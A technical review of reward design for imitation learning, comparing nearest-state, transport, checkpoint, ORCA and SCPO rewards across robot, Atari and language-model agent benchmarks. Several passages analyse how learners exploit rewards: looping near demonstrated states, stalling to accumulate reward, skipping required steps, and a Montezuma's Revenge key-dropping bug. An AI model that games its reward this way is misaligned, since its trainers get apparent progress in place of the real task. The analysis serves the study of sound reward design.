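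Dong and colleagues conclude that order makes similarity usable when the learner explores, but their results suggest that the largest improvement comes from giving each reference frame a fixed share of the learner's frames. Transport does this while ignoring order, and it still scored 392. Respecting order adds another 20 to 60 points. The fixed share both limits repeated matches and requires the learner to visit every stage, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. Plain segment matching beat transport on all nine tasks, but by less than one percentage point on three of them. Smoothing the rewards over neighbouring steps accounts for about half of segment matching's final lead.

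The fault in the nearest-state rule appears during exploration, when the learner can produce whatever behaviour the reward favours. Staying still near the first frame of the demonstration scores well from the first step, so the learner doesn't need to discover a loop. Dong and colleagues likewise give the initial states as an example of states that earn high rewards at the wrong stage of the task.

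A fixed dataset contains only what earlier robots did, and offline training methods keep the learner close to those actions. If no robot in the data stands still in a demonstrated pose, the learner has little chance to discover that standing still earns a high reward. The reward then only has to rank the actions in the data, and nearness to a good run is often enough for that. Running also suits this reward because a gait repeats the same poses, so repeated matches are part of the task. In the maze, the trainers also followed earlier work in subtracting 2 from every reward, which makes lingering less attractive.

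Dong and colleagues support this with a bound on how much better an offline learner could do with transport rewards than with nearest-state rewards. The bound depends on how often the two rules' rewards differ and by how much. They argue that it should be small both when the data are close to expert level, because the two rules then nearly agree, and when the data are poor, because most steps then score badly under either rule.

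The offline rankings depend on the training algorithm. The table's figures come from IQL. With another algorithm, ReBRAC, all four rules scored between 752 and 759 on the running robots after tuning, compared with 796 for the true reward. Before tuning, nearest state led with 748, and segment matching trailed at 680 because it failed almost completely on one dataset. The tuned figures use the best settings from a grid for each dataset, so they are better evidence of what the rules can achieve than of what a trainer without the true reward would get.

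Nearest-state rewards are still used for fixed datasets. Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, compare short stretches of a run instead of single states. A neural network turns each stretch into a list of numbers, and the reward depends on how close that list is to the lists for the nearest expert stretches. Comparing stretches can distinguish moving towards a state from moving away from it, but the reward still doesn't limit how often the learner matches the same stretch.

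Order did matter offline when Dong and colleagues used more demonstrations. They raised the number from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, scored each run against every demonstration separately, and kept the scores from the one that gave the highest total. As they added demonstrations, results got worse with nearest-state and transport rewards but held steady with TemporalOT and segment matching. Each extra demonstration gives a poor run another chance to resemble something. A resemblance at any stage can raise the run's score unless the reward accounts for order, in which case it has to occur at the right time.

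The added demonstrations were also slightly worse, because the researchers chose demonstrations from highest true score to lowest. That could explain some decline, but not why it affected only the two rules that ignore order. Using many demonstrations also makes transport slow to compute. With 20 demonstrations, labelling one maze dataset took 48 minutes with transport and 58 with TemporalOT, while training the robot on the labelled data took 20 minutes.

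## Requiring the demonstrated steps in order

Unlike any of the path-matching rules, a checklist can limit repeated matches, enforce order and allow a different pace all at once. The trainer takes a series of checkpoints from the demonstration and tracks which one is next. When the learner's similarity to that checkpoint passes a threshold, the trainer gives a fixed reward and moves on to the following checkpoint.

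In the kitchen example, each of the five checkpoints earns a reward of 1, so completing the task earns 5. A learner that walks back and forth between the fridge and the counter earns only 1, for first reaching the fridge, because the next reward requires taking the apple. The checklist contains no times, so each step can take any length of time.

### Learning Atari games from YouTube

In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) used a checklist to train agents on three Atari games where points are very rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player needs about 100 steps to reach the first points, and an agent trained only on the game's score never earned any.

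The videos differed from the agent's own screen in colour, resolution and framing, so Aytar and colleagues trained a neural network on three videos of each game to make the two comparable. The network learned to estimate the time between two frames, or between a frame and a snippet of sound. This training encouraged the network to represent things that change as the game advances, such as the player's position and the items collected. The researchers then took a checkpoint every 16 frames from another video, and the agent earned 0.5 when the cosine similarity between its screen and the checkpoint exceeded 0.5.

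After checkpoint n, the agent could collect n + 1 or n + 2, so it could miss one checkpoint but not two in a row. A video of 9,000 frames would give 562 checkpoints and a total reward of at most 281, however long the agent played. The agent also received its distance to the next two checkpoints as an input, because otherwise two visits to the same room could look identical even though only one earned a reward.

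| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent with expert demonstrations | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Average human | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| Checkpoints only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Checkpoints and game score | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

The earlier agent had access to the demonstrators' actions and rewards, which YouTube videos do not contain. The choice of similarity measure was essential. When Aytar and colleagues compared raw pixels instead, the agent reached about 17,000 points in Private Eye and made no progress in the other two games.

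A high score in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't always mean progress. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug in which an agent carrying a key can jump off a rope in one room, lose the key and collect a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can repeat this forever. The checklist gives no reward for such a loop, but an agent that also trains on the game's score could still learn it. Aytar and colleagues' agents, however, cleared the whole first level with each of the three videos they tried as a source of checkpoints. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), clearing the level requires at least three of the four keys and visits to at least 15 of the 24 rooms, so the agents must have made real progress.

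Aytar and colleagues did not test the checkpoints without the required order, so their experiments don't show how much it contributed. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, supposed that the order was meant to stop the agent from staying in the same states and collecting the same reward repeatedly. Reward collected in a loop would keep adding up without progress, which supports this explanation, but it remains an inference.

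A checklist can also use exact tests instead of similarity. *Mind-Studio* (2026) divides part of Montezuma's Revenge into eight milestones, including climbing a ladder, obtaining a key and returning to a door. A counter rises by one only when the agent reaches the next milestone in the real game. This avoids errors caused by measuring similarity, but someone has to write a test for each milestone.

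### Ordered coverage

A threshold gives the learner nothing for coming close to a checkpoint, and a checkpoint that it can't match may block all further reward. ORCA, the rule that Huey and colleagues propose, uses a graded score instead. For the learner's frame xₜ and reference frame yⱼ, let

P(t, j) = exp(−λ d(xₜ, yⱼ)),

where d is the distance between the frames and λ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. Huey and colleagues treat P(t, j) as the probability that the learner occupies reference frame j at time t. It is 1 for a perfect match.

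The coverage C(t, j) is the probability that the learner has visited reference frames 1 to j in order by time t:

C(t, j) = the larger of C(t−1, j) and P(t, j) · C(t, j−1).

The first term preserves what the learner has already achieved. The second multiplies its coverage of the earlier frames by how well it matches frame j now. For the first reference frame, the coverage is simply the best match so far. If the reference has m frames, the reward is

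rₜ = C(t, m−1) · P(t, m).

The reward is therefore high only if the learner has covered everything before the last frame and is now at the last frame. It depends only on what the learner has done so far, so the trainer can calculate it during the episode.

Suppose the robot arm has to press just three of the buttons, in the order A, B, C. A and C are each at a distance of 1 from B and 2 from each other. To keep the numbers simple, let P halve with each unit of distance. The first learner advances:

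| Time | Position | C(t, 1) | C(t, 2) | C(t, 3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second learner stalls at B:

| Time | Position | C(t, 1) | C(t, 2) | C(t, 3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the learner's coverage for B is already 0.5 because the learner is fairly close to B. At time 2, it reaches B after A, so the coverage rises to 1 × 1 = 1. The learner that then moves on to C doubles its reward, while the one that stays at B gains nothing further.

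If the first learner stays at C, it earns a reward of 1 at every later step. Huey and colleagues intended this, since a robot should usually keep the door open or the ball in the basket once it has finished. If they had used C(t, m) as the reward, the learner could have touched C once, left and kept the full reward, because coverage never falls. Because the formula includes P(t, m), going back to B lowers the reward to 0.5.

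ORCA also correctly ranks the prompt learner above the hesitant one in the four-button example, where the demonstration was A A A B C D. The learner that finishes promptly and rests at D earns 3.69 in six steps, while the one that copies the hesitation and stops at B earns 0.56. One frame at A can cover all three copies of A in the demonstration, so the prompt learner doesn't need to wait there.

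### What the proofs establish

Huey and colleagues prove two properties of the rule. The ordering property applies when two learners both occupy frame j at time t, but only one occupied frame j − 1 beforehand. The one that took the steps in order receives the higher reward at time t. The coverage property applies when two learners with the same history are both at frame j − 1. If one stays there and the other moves closer to frame j than either has been before, the one that moves receives the higher reward.

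Both properties compare the rewards at a single moment. They don't guarantee that every completed attempt earns a higher return than every incomplete one.

The coverage property can also fail when the demonstration returns to an earlier position. Suppose the reference is A, B, A. A learner that stays at A has a coverage of 0.5 for B and already matches the final frame, so its reward is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A learner that moves to B has a coverage of 1 for B but a match of only 0.5 with the final frame, so its reward is also 0.5. If it takes a curved route to B, it may pass a point 0.6 from A and 0.9 from B, where its reward is only 0.35. The proof correctly shows that coverage of B rises, but it assumes the two learners are otherwise identical, when moving towards B also takes the learner away from the final frame and lowers P(t, m).

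### Results with misaligned demonstrations

The experiments compared ORCA with a threshold checklist and the path-matching rules. The misaligned Meta-World demonstrations were the same ones used in the earlier comparison, sped up unevenly, and the score was again how long the robot was successful relative to the expert. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot had to raise or lower its arms and stay standing, and the score was the number of successful steps out of 120.

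Huey and colleagues trained ORCA in two ways, either from the start or after spending half the training steps on the TemporalOT reward.

| Reward | Meta-World, misaligned | Meta-World, aligned | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA after TemporalOT | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |
| ORCA from the start | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| Threshold checklist | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
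| Time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |

ORCA's advantage on misaligned demonstrations is large but uneven across tasks. It averaged 0.50 over the ten Meta-World tasks, and five of them account for about 90% of its total score. It scored 0.04 or less on inserting a block, pushing a cylinder and shooting a basketball.

The threshold checklist differed from the one in the Atari work. At every step, it gave a reward equal to the number of frames completed so far plus the similarity to the current frame. The comparison therefore supports graded coverage over a strict threshold, but it doesn't test a checklist that rewards each checkpoint only once.

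The Humanoid demonstrations consisted of ten frames interpolated between the starting and final poses, which an unstable robot can't follow at an even speed. ORCA's result of 43.3 was about three times that of plain optimal transport, the best rule here that matches individual frames. Huey and colleagues report a 6.6-fold improvement over the best such rule, but that figure compares ORCA with TemporalOT, which did worse than plain optimal transport.

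This comparison may also be biased. The trainers multiplied the matching reward by a confidence score, which drops when an image is unfamiliar, for example after the robot has fallen. This lowers ORCA's positive reward. Transport and time-warping rewards are negative, so the same multiplication would move them closer to zero and reduce the penalty for falling. If Huey and colleagues applied the published formula unchanged to every rule, this may explain part of the gap. All the rules also came with an extra reward for staying upright.

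Pretraining ORCA with TemporalOT helped when that reward had taught the learner something useful. With aligned demonstrations, it raised ORCA's average from 0.33 to 0.57. On Humanoid, where TemporalOT mostly failed, pretraining used up half the training and lowered the average from 62.7 to 43.3. The score for holding both arms out to the sides fell from 72.7 to 8.5. With misaligned demonstrations, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.49, but the effect varied widely by task. Pretraining raised the score for pushing a bottle with a stick from 0.46 to 1.25 and lowered the score for opening a door from 1.60 to 0.89.

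### Long demonstrations

In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested ORCA while developing a different reward. They used ten Meta-World tasks with 100 demonstrations each and more varied starting positions. ORCA could outperform an improved form of optimal transport, but its results varied widely between tasks. The researchers attribute this to ORCA's formula, which lets the learner skip frames without a penalty and multiplies so many scores together that long demonstrations become hard to match.

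The formula penalises a skipped frame because it multiplies the scores for every reference frame. If the three-button learner goes straight from A to C, its coverage of B stays at 0.5 and so does its reward at C. But when neighbouring video frames look almost the same, as they often do, skipping one barely lowers the reward.

The objection to long demonstrations is stronger. If the learner matches every frame at 0.95, the product of those values is about 0.13 for 40 frames and 0.002 for 125. Huey and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Training with ORCA from the start worked better with the accelerated demonstrations (0.49) than with the original ones (0.33). The accelerated demonstrations have only 28–36% as many frames, so the product has fewer factors.

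The product also limits ORCA's tolerance of pauses in the demonstration. A pause adds no difficulty if the learner matches the pose perfectly, but at a match of 0.95, a 20-frame pause multiplies all later rewards by 0.36. In a further test on three tasks, slower demonstrations reduced ORCA's performance more than faster ones did. The robots that failed followed the general movement but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. Huey and colleagues point out that poor initial training with TemporalOT may also have contributed.

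### Reward for incomplete steps

Partial coverage gives the learner something to improve on, but it also rewards a step the learner never completes. In one Meta-World task, the robot must pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle. When Huey and colleagues trained with ORCA from the start, the arm went straight to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. The arm began close to the stick, so it already had partial coverage of the early frames, and it then matched the later frames well.

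Discounting makes such shortcuts more attractive. Suppose skipping a frame halves all later rewards, while covering it properly delays them by k steps, during which the learner gets no reward. In a long episode, the shortcut gives a higher return when γᵏ < 0.5. At γ = 0.9, as in these experiments, a delay of seven steps is enough. If skipping the frame lowers later rewards by only a tenth, a delay of two steps is enough.

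Pretraining with TemporalOT partly solved the problem by first teaching the arm to spend time on every stage. With aligned demonstrations, it raised the score on this task from 0 to 0.48. *RoboStep* (2026) has a more direct solution for the same task, a reward program with four stages, one of which tests whether the robot is holding the stick and has lifted it. However, the program needs the positions of the stick, bottle and gripper, which the simulator provides and a plain video does not.

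A stalled learner also keeps earning reward. In the three-button example, it receives 0.5 for every step at B. This does no harm in an episode of fixed length, because the learner could earn 1 per step by moving to C and staying there. But if the episode ended when the learner reached C, finishing would earn a total of 1.625, and a stalled learner would have earned more than that by its fifth step. ORCA therefore relies on the episode continuing long enough after the learner finishes for finishing to earn more than stalling.

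Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, ran into the accumulation problem when they used ORCA to compare short stretches of robot behaviour. They trained a robot to prefer the stretch that showed more progress. Adding up ORCA's rewards favours the wrong stretch, because two steps waiting at B total 1.0, while moving from A to B totals only 0.625. With these sums, the success rate for lifting a cube fell from 44.0% before training to 32.0%. Comparing stretches by the change in ORCA reward instead raised it to 96.7%.

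Across the five tasks, ORCA's average success rate was 46.7% with summed rewards and 74.5% with the change in reward. Time warping averaged 61.7% with summed rewards, so ORCA's ordered coverage alone gave it no advantage. Using the change in reward lowered time warping's average slightly, to 58.1%. Luu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from combining ordered coverage with the change in reward.

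The ORCA paper describes its score as never falling over time, which is true of the coverage but not of the reward, because the reward also depends on the current match to the final frame. The reward therefore falls when a robot backs away from the goal, even if the robot needs to back away to complete the task.

### Small objects and unreachable frames

Any reward based on images depends on whether the distance measure captures what matters for the task. On the cylinder-pushing task, ORCA scored 0.00 with pretraining and 0.02 without. Huey and colleagues suspect the image encoder is the cause, since the cylinder is small and the distances between frames are noisy. The threshold checklist did best but scored only 0.07. For Humanoid, standard encoders were too inaccurate to use, so Huey and colleagues trained a network on 9,038 images to predict the positions of the robot's joints.

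Luu and colleagues compared three encoders on the task of placing a square nut on a rod. The robot succeeded 39.3% of the time before training. Training with their method raised this to 72.0% with an encoder called R3M, but only to 52.7% and 42.7% with the other two. An alternative is to describe the objects explicitly. *GORDON* (2026) converts each video into graphs of the objects in the scene and rewards the robot for approaching the arrangement at the end of the demonstration.

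A demonstration may also contain a position that the learner cannot reach, perhaps because its body differs from the demonstrator's. With a strict threshold, such a frame blocks all later rewards. With the Atari checklist, the agent could skip one such checkpoint but not two in a row. In ORCA, a frame that the learner can match at only 0.1 reduces all later rewards to a tenth, and three such frames in sequence reduce them to a thousandth. The reward stays above zero but may become too small to learn from. Huey and colleagues list unreachable frames as a limitation and expect the learner to fail in such cases.

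### When another order would also work

In some tasks the order is essential. A learner can't usefully heat the apple before taking it from the fridge. In others the order doesn't matter, but the demonstrator still had to choose one. If buttons A and B could come in either order before C, a learner that presses B, A, C has completed the task, but ORCA gives it a reward of 0.5 at C, the same as it would get if it left out B.

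*Beyond Pixels* (2026), which learns rewards for robots from a few demonstrations, gives the example of attaching four legs to a table. The legs can go on in 24 orders, but a reward learned from demonstrations in one order discourages the other 23. The paper also describes a peg that jams as the robot pushes it into a hole. The robot has to pull the peg partly out before trying again, but a reward for steady progress penalises pulling it out. ORCA limits this penalty because pulling back doesn't erase the coverage. But if the jammed peg looks almost fully inserted, pulling it out still lowers the reward by reducing the match to the final frame.

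A reward machine tracks which subgoals the learner has completed and gives rewards accordingly. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) compares machines built from a single sequence of steps with machines built from partial-order plans, which specify only the orderings that matter. If a partial-order plan allows a given sequence, a learner using the plan can acquire any policy that it could acquire from the sequence alone. Fixing the order can therefore rule out good solutions without making any new ones available. But writing a partial-order plan requires knowing which orderings matter, and a single video shows only the order that the demonstrator chose.

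Luu and colleagues use several demonstrations instead. They compare each stretch of behaviour with every demonstration and keep the highest score, so a robot can follow one demonstration at first and another later. On the square-nut task, the robot succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% when they averaged the scores. Keeping the highest score helps only if the demonstrations include the learner's approach. They used 40 demonstrations for this task. That many could cover all 24 orders for attaching a table's four legs, but six interchangeable parts can be attached in 720 orders.

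## Crediting each reference step only once

A demonstration may come from a different kitchen or follow an order of steps that the learner never uses. Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization (SCPO), Xu and colleagues' method for language-model agents, avoids these mismatches by taking its reference from the learner's own attempts. The agent tries each task eight times from the same starting state. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the longest successful attempt becomes the reference. Steps in a failed attempt can then earn credit for resembling reference steps, but each reference step can be credited only once per failed attempt.

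Agents often return to the same state in the kind of training that SCPO modifies. SCPO builds on GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. They counted how often each state came up across eight attempts at an ALFWorld task. After ten rounds of training, about 22% of the states had come up at least ten times, so at least one attempt must have returned to each of them. By round 75, the share had fallen to about 15%.

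### From similarity to credit

The trainer first removes invalid commands and steps without effect from both the reference and the failed attempts, so retried steps can't earn any reward. These steps are easy to identify in ALFWorld, which returns "Nothing happens" both when a command fails and when it changes nothing.

The filter doesn't remove every useless step. For example, walking from the fridge to the counter changes the agent's position and produces an ordinary reply. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) shows a similar problem in *WebShop*, a simulated online shop, where a trained agent opens the page of a men's polo shirt and clicks the same option until it runs out of steps. If each click returns a full product page, a filter that looks for empty replies won't remove these clicks.

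Next, a pair-scoring model compares every remaining failed step with every reference step. Each step's text consists of the command and the reply. Xu and colleagues use BGE-Reranker-v2-m3, a general-purpose model like those search engines use to sort results, and keep its weights fixed throughout training. The model reads the two texts together, which allows a closer comparison than embeddings do but takes more computation. With 40 failed steps and 15 reference steps, it has to process 600 pairs, while an embedding model would process only 55 texts. SCPO adds 29 seconds to each training step, or about 10%, and the scoring accounts for nearly all of it.

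Let M be the similarity of a pair, between 0 and 1. A failed step earns credit only if M is at least 0.6 and the match advances the credited frontier, the furthest reference position for which the attempt has already earned credit. The credit is then

c = (M − 0.4) / 0.6.

A similarity of 0.6 earns a reward of 0.33, 0.8 earns 0.67, and a perfect match earns 1. A similarity of 0.59 earns nothing, whereas ORCA would give it partial coverage. If the reference has m steps after filtering, a failed attempt can earn at most m, however long it lasts.

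### Tracing the matcher in the kitchen

The paper describes the matching rule in two ways that don't quite agree. In the main text, a step can earn credit at any sufficiently similar reference position beyond the frontier. The pseudocode in the appendix, which is based on the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm for finding a word in a text, keeps track of a position in the reference and compares the learner's step only with the next reference step.

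If the learner's step matches the current reference step, the matcher moves forward one step in the reference, and the learner earns credit if the matcher is now further along than it has ever been. If the steps don't match, the matcher drops back, usually to the start. It drops back only part of the way if the last few matched steps could also count as the reference's opening steps. It then tries the learner's step again from the new place.

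Take the five-step kitchen reference, and suppose that matching steps have a similarity of 0.94, which earns 0.9, while all other pairs are below 0.6. One learner forgets the apple on its first visit to the fridge, goes back for it, and runs out of time before it reaches the table. The pseudocode gives it the following credit:

| Learner's step | Place in reference | Credited frontier | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
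| go to fridge | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| go to microwave | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| go to fridge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| take apple | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| go to microwave | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| heat apple | 4 | 4 | 0.9 |

The second visit to the fridge earns no reward, but it returns the matcher to the position where it can credit taking the apple. The total reward is 3.6.

The main text gives this learner only 2.7. It credits the first trip to the microwave as step 3, which moves the frontier past "take apple", so taking the apple later earns nothing. The two versions compare as follows, with the steps in order of time:

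| Failed attempt | Main text | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge, counter, fridge, counter, … | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fridge, microwave without the apple | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Fridge, take apple, cabinet, microwave, heat apple | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Fridge, microwave, fridge, take apple, microwave, heat apple | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Both versions solve the endless-loop problem. Under the best-match rule, fifty walks at 0.8 each would earn 40, but here the learner earns 0.9 once.

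The pseudocode is stricter when the learner skips a step. In the second row, it gives no credit for walking to the microwave empty-handed, which seems right. It is also much stricter about irrelevant steps. In the third row, the learner stops at a cabinet on its way to the microwave. That breaks the match, so heating the apple earns nothing, although it is real progress. The learner could earn more only by again going to the fridge, taking the apple and going to the microwave, with no other step in between.

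### How the credit enters training

GiGPO gives each step an advantage with two parts:

A = A_E + ωA_S.

A_E is the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt, and A_S compares the discounted returns of steps taken from the same state. Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1. SCPO changes only A_S, by adding α times the credit to the return of the step that earned it. The coefficient α is 0.5 for ALFWorld and 1 for WebShop.

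Suppose all eight learners reach the fridge and two of them complete the task. Success earns 1, and γ is 0.95, so taking the apple has a return of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 in the two successful attempts. Two other learners also take the apple but fail later, and the remaining four walk away without it. If the two failed learners match the reference perfectly, SCPO raises their return for this step from 0 to 0.5. The total advantages become:

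| Action at the fridge | GiGPO | With SCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the apple, later succeeds | +3.46 | +3.16 |
| Takes the apple, later fails | −1.15 | −0.13 |
| Walks away, later fails | −1.15 | −1.51 |

GiGPO alone gives the same −1.15 to every step in the last two rows, whether or not the learner took the apple. SCPO separates these steps because its credit removes most of the penalty for taking the apple. Some penalty remains because A_E still counts the attempt as a failure. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave the success label unchanged so that no amount of similarity can turn a failed attempt into a successful one.

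The comparison between steps can also cancel the credit or enlarge it. If no other step in the group started from the same state, the step's return equals the average, so A_S is zero whether or not the step is credited. If only failed attempts reached the state, every return is zero apart from any credit. When one of eight such steps is credited, its A_S is +2.65, whether the credit is large or small.

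Besides the frontier rule, SCPO protects against loops by keeping credit out of the discounted sum, so a step earns nothing for leading to credited steps later. A learner therefore can't make an early step look better by following it with fifty similar ones. Without the frontier rule, however, training could still reinforce each of those fifty steps directly.

### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

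ALFWorld has six types of task: putting an object somewhere (Pick), doing so after cleaning, heating or cooling it (Clean, Heat and Cool), examining an object under a lamp (Look), and placing two objects (Pick2). In WebShop, the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits a description. Feng and colleagues put the catalogue at over 1.1 million products. A purchase that fits only partly earns a partial score but doesn't count as a success. SCPO uses a WebShop attempt as the reference only if it scores above 9 out of 10.

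Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over training runs. HGPO is a later method related to GiGPO that also accounts for how an attempt reached a state.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 66.1 ± 3.7 |
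| GiGPO | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 65.0 ± 3.2 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 3.2 |
| HGPO | 92.8 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 4.0 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 78.5 ± 1.4 |
| SCPO | 93.7 ± 4.1 | 74.8 ± 2.0 | 95.3 ± 1.6 | 77.5 ± 3.0 |

SCPO beat GiGPO in all four settings, by 4.5 to 9.8 points. It did about as well as HGPO, which trained for 160 rounds instead of 150. SCPO's 0.9-point lead over HGPO on ALFWorld is far smaller than the variation between its own runs.

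On the smaller model, SCPO's largest gains over GiGPO were on Look (67.5 to 88.6), Pick2 (76.4 to 90.9) and Cool (79.8 to 92.8). Xu and colleagues say this is because failed attempts at these tasks contain the most partial progress. But these were also GiGPO's three weakest task types, and it already scored over 94 on the others, so they had little room to improve.

The comparison with GiGPO is only partly controlled. Xu and colleagues copied GiGPO's settings but took its results from the original paper instead of training it again. In their analysis of SCPO's settings, they also describe its 93.7% as the best checkpoint within 150 training steps. They evaluated the model every five steps on 128 episodes, and chance can move such a result by two or three points. Choosing the highest of up to 30 evaluations therefore tends to overstate performance. If GiGPO's figure wasn't chosen the same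 way, part of the seven-point gap comes from this selection.

Matched runs can give much smaller differences. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) compares a new method with matched runs of GraphGPO, another method for assigning credit to steps. The average gain on ALFWorld was 1.0 point for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger. Still, SCPO outperforms GiGPO on two benchmarks and two model sizes, so it probably helps to some extent.

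Other methods have since scored higher than SCPO on the smaller model. *GraphHCA* (2026) reports 95.7 ± 1.2 on ALFWorld. *TSBPO* (2026) reports 97.8% on ALFWorld and 81.1% on WebShop, using checkpoints that were not chosen for having the highest score. TSBPO's model had supervised training first, so its results aren't directly comparable with SCPO's.

### Removing the frontier rule

In the most relevant experiment, Xu and colleagues let reference steps earn credit again and left the rest of SCPO unchanged. They tested this variant and two others with the smaller model on ALFWorld. All figures come from three training runs.

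| Task type | Full SCPO | No frontier rule | Order of time | Shortest reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 96.0 ± 4.4 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 97.0 ± 3.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Look | 88.6 ± 12.7 | 66.5 ± 10.4 | 82.8 ± 0.9 | 81.5 ± 8.5 |
| Clean | 93.4 ± 8.2 | 95.7 ± 2.1 | 89.0 ± 3.9 | 93.3 ± 6.7 |
| Heat | 96.5 ± 3.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 95.8 ± 7.2 | 93.8 ± 6.3 |
| Cool | 92.8 ± 12.5 | 85.7 ± 9.3 | 86.0 ± 14.0 | 94.7 ± 2.3 |
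| Pick2 | 90.9 ± 3.4 | 77.8 ± 12.3 | 85.2 ± 7.8 | 80.5 ± 10.2 |
| All | 93.7 ± 4.1 | 90.1 ± 1.6 | 90.4 ± 2.0 | 91.7 ± 2.7 |

Without the frontier rule, overall success fell by 3.6 points. Results varied enough between runs that, with three runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the drop could be due to chance. All three variants are also compared with the same three runs of full SCPO, so if those runs happened to go well, every change would look harmful.

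The results by task are more suggestive. Look fell by 22 points and Pick2 by 13, while Pick, Clean and Heat rose by 2 to 4. Repeated credit could plausibly do the most damage in Pick2, because the agent can place the first object and then repeat steps from that half of the task. In Look, the agent must find both an object and a lamp, which can involve a lot of similar walking.

But these are also small samples. The standard test set described by Shridhar and colleagues has 140 tasks, including 13 Look and 24 Pick2 tasks. If the 128 evaluation episodes have the same mix, each evaluation contains about 12 Look and 22 Pick2 tasks, and each drop amounts to about three episodes.

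Xu and colleagues conclude that repeated credit inflates the reward without reflecting new progress. The inflation follows from the formula, but they don't report how much credit the learner received without the frontier rule, or whether it repeated itself more. Without the rule, the learner's success rate was still above GiGPO's published 86.7%, so repeated credit didn't make performance collapse. This may be because the credit never enters the return of the whole attempt. The experiment provides weak evidence that the frontier rule improves performance, and little evidence about how badly a similarity reward would fail if the trainer summed it over an attempt.

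### Processing steps out of order

The traces above follow the learner's steps in chronological order, but by default SCPO uses the order in which the training software arranged them to balance the amount of text across GPUs. The balancing code in verl, the library the software is built on, divides a batch into parts with similar total length and keeps the original order within each part.

Suppose a learner does the first four kitchen steps correctly, but steps 1 and 3 land in one part and steps 2 and 4 in another. The matcher then receives them out of order: the fridge, the microwave, taking the apple, and heating it. The pseudocode gives a total of 0.9 and the main text gives 2.7, although both would give 3.6 if the steps were in chronological order. Using a different number of GPUs could change how the steps are divided, and so change the credit.

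The reordering doesn't affect the limit on total credit, but it weakens the link between credit and progress. If the learner visits the fridge ten times, the single credit for that step may go to the tenth visit instead of the first. Steps done in the wrong order can also earn credit if the software rearranges them into the right order.

Xu and colleagues defend the reordering by arguing that, in chronological order, the templated navigation at the start of an attempt would use up the reference positions before more informative steps could be matched to them. The default order reached 93.7%, compared with 90.4% for chronological order, but this difference could also be due to chance.

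They also found that the default order credits more steps, 12.0 per failed attempt compared with 9.7. This is puzzling. Under the pseudocode, the tenth reference step can earn credit only after ten steps in a row have matched the first ten of the reference, and rearranging an attempt should normally break up such runs. Ten steps is also a lot for ALFWorld. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that successful attempts by a trained agent of the same size average 8.65 steps. The reference will often be longer than this average because it is the longest success in its group, but the average failed attempt would still have to match a large part of it.

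One possible explanation is that many different steps clear the 0.6 threshold, so the matches depend little on the order of events. Another is that the code is more lenient than the pseudocode. Xu and colleagues planned to release the code after submission, and reading it would settle the question.

### Detours in the reference

A successful attempt can also contain repetition. Suppose the reference goes to the fridge, the counter and the fridge again before taking the apple. A failed learner that walks back and forth between the fridge and the counter now earns 2.7 instead of 0.9, because its first three walks match three different reference positions. Further walks earn nothing, so the reference limits the reward for repetition. But choosing the longest successful attempt as the reference makes such detours more likely.

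An efficient learner may lose credit for the same reason. If it takes the apple on its first visit, it skips the detour, and the matcher in the pseudocode loses track of its position in the reference.

When Xu and colleagues used the shortest success as the reference instead, overall performance fell from 93.7% to 91.7%. They suggest that a short reference concentrates credit on a single efficient path and discourages exploration, while a long one offers more intermediate steps to match. The two-point difference is too small to establish this, and scores on Cool and Pick were slightly higher with the short reference. They didn't test a long reference with the loops removed, which would keep the extra steps without rewarding repetition.

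### Similar steps with different effects

Two steps can have a high similarity and still do different things. Suppose the pair-scoring model gives "go to cabinet" a similarity of 0.7 to "go to microwave". If a learner takes the apple and then walks to the cabinet, that walk earns 0.5 and uses up step 3, so its later walk to the microwave earns nothing.

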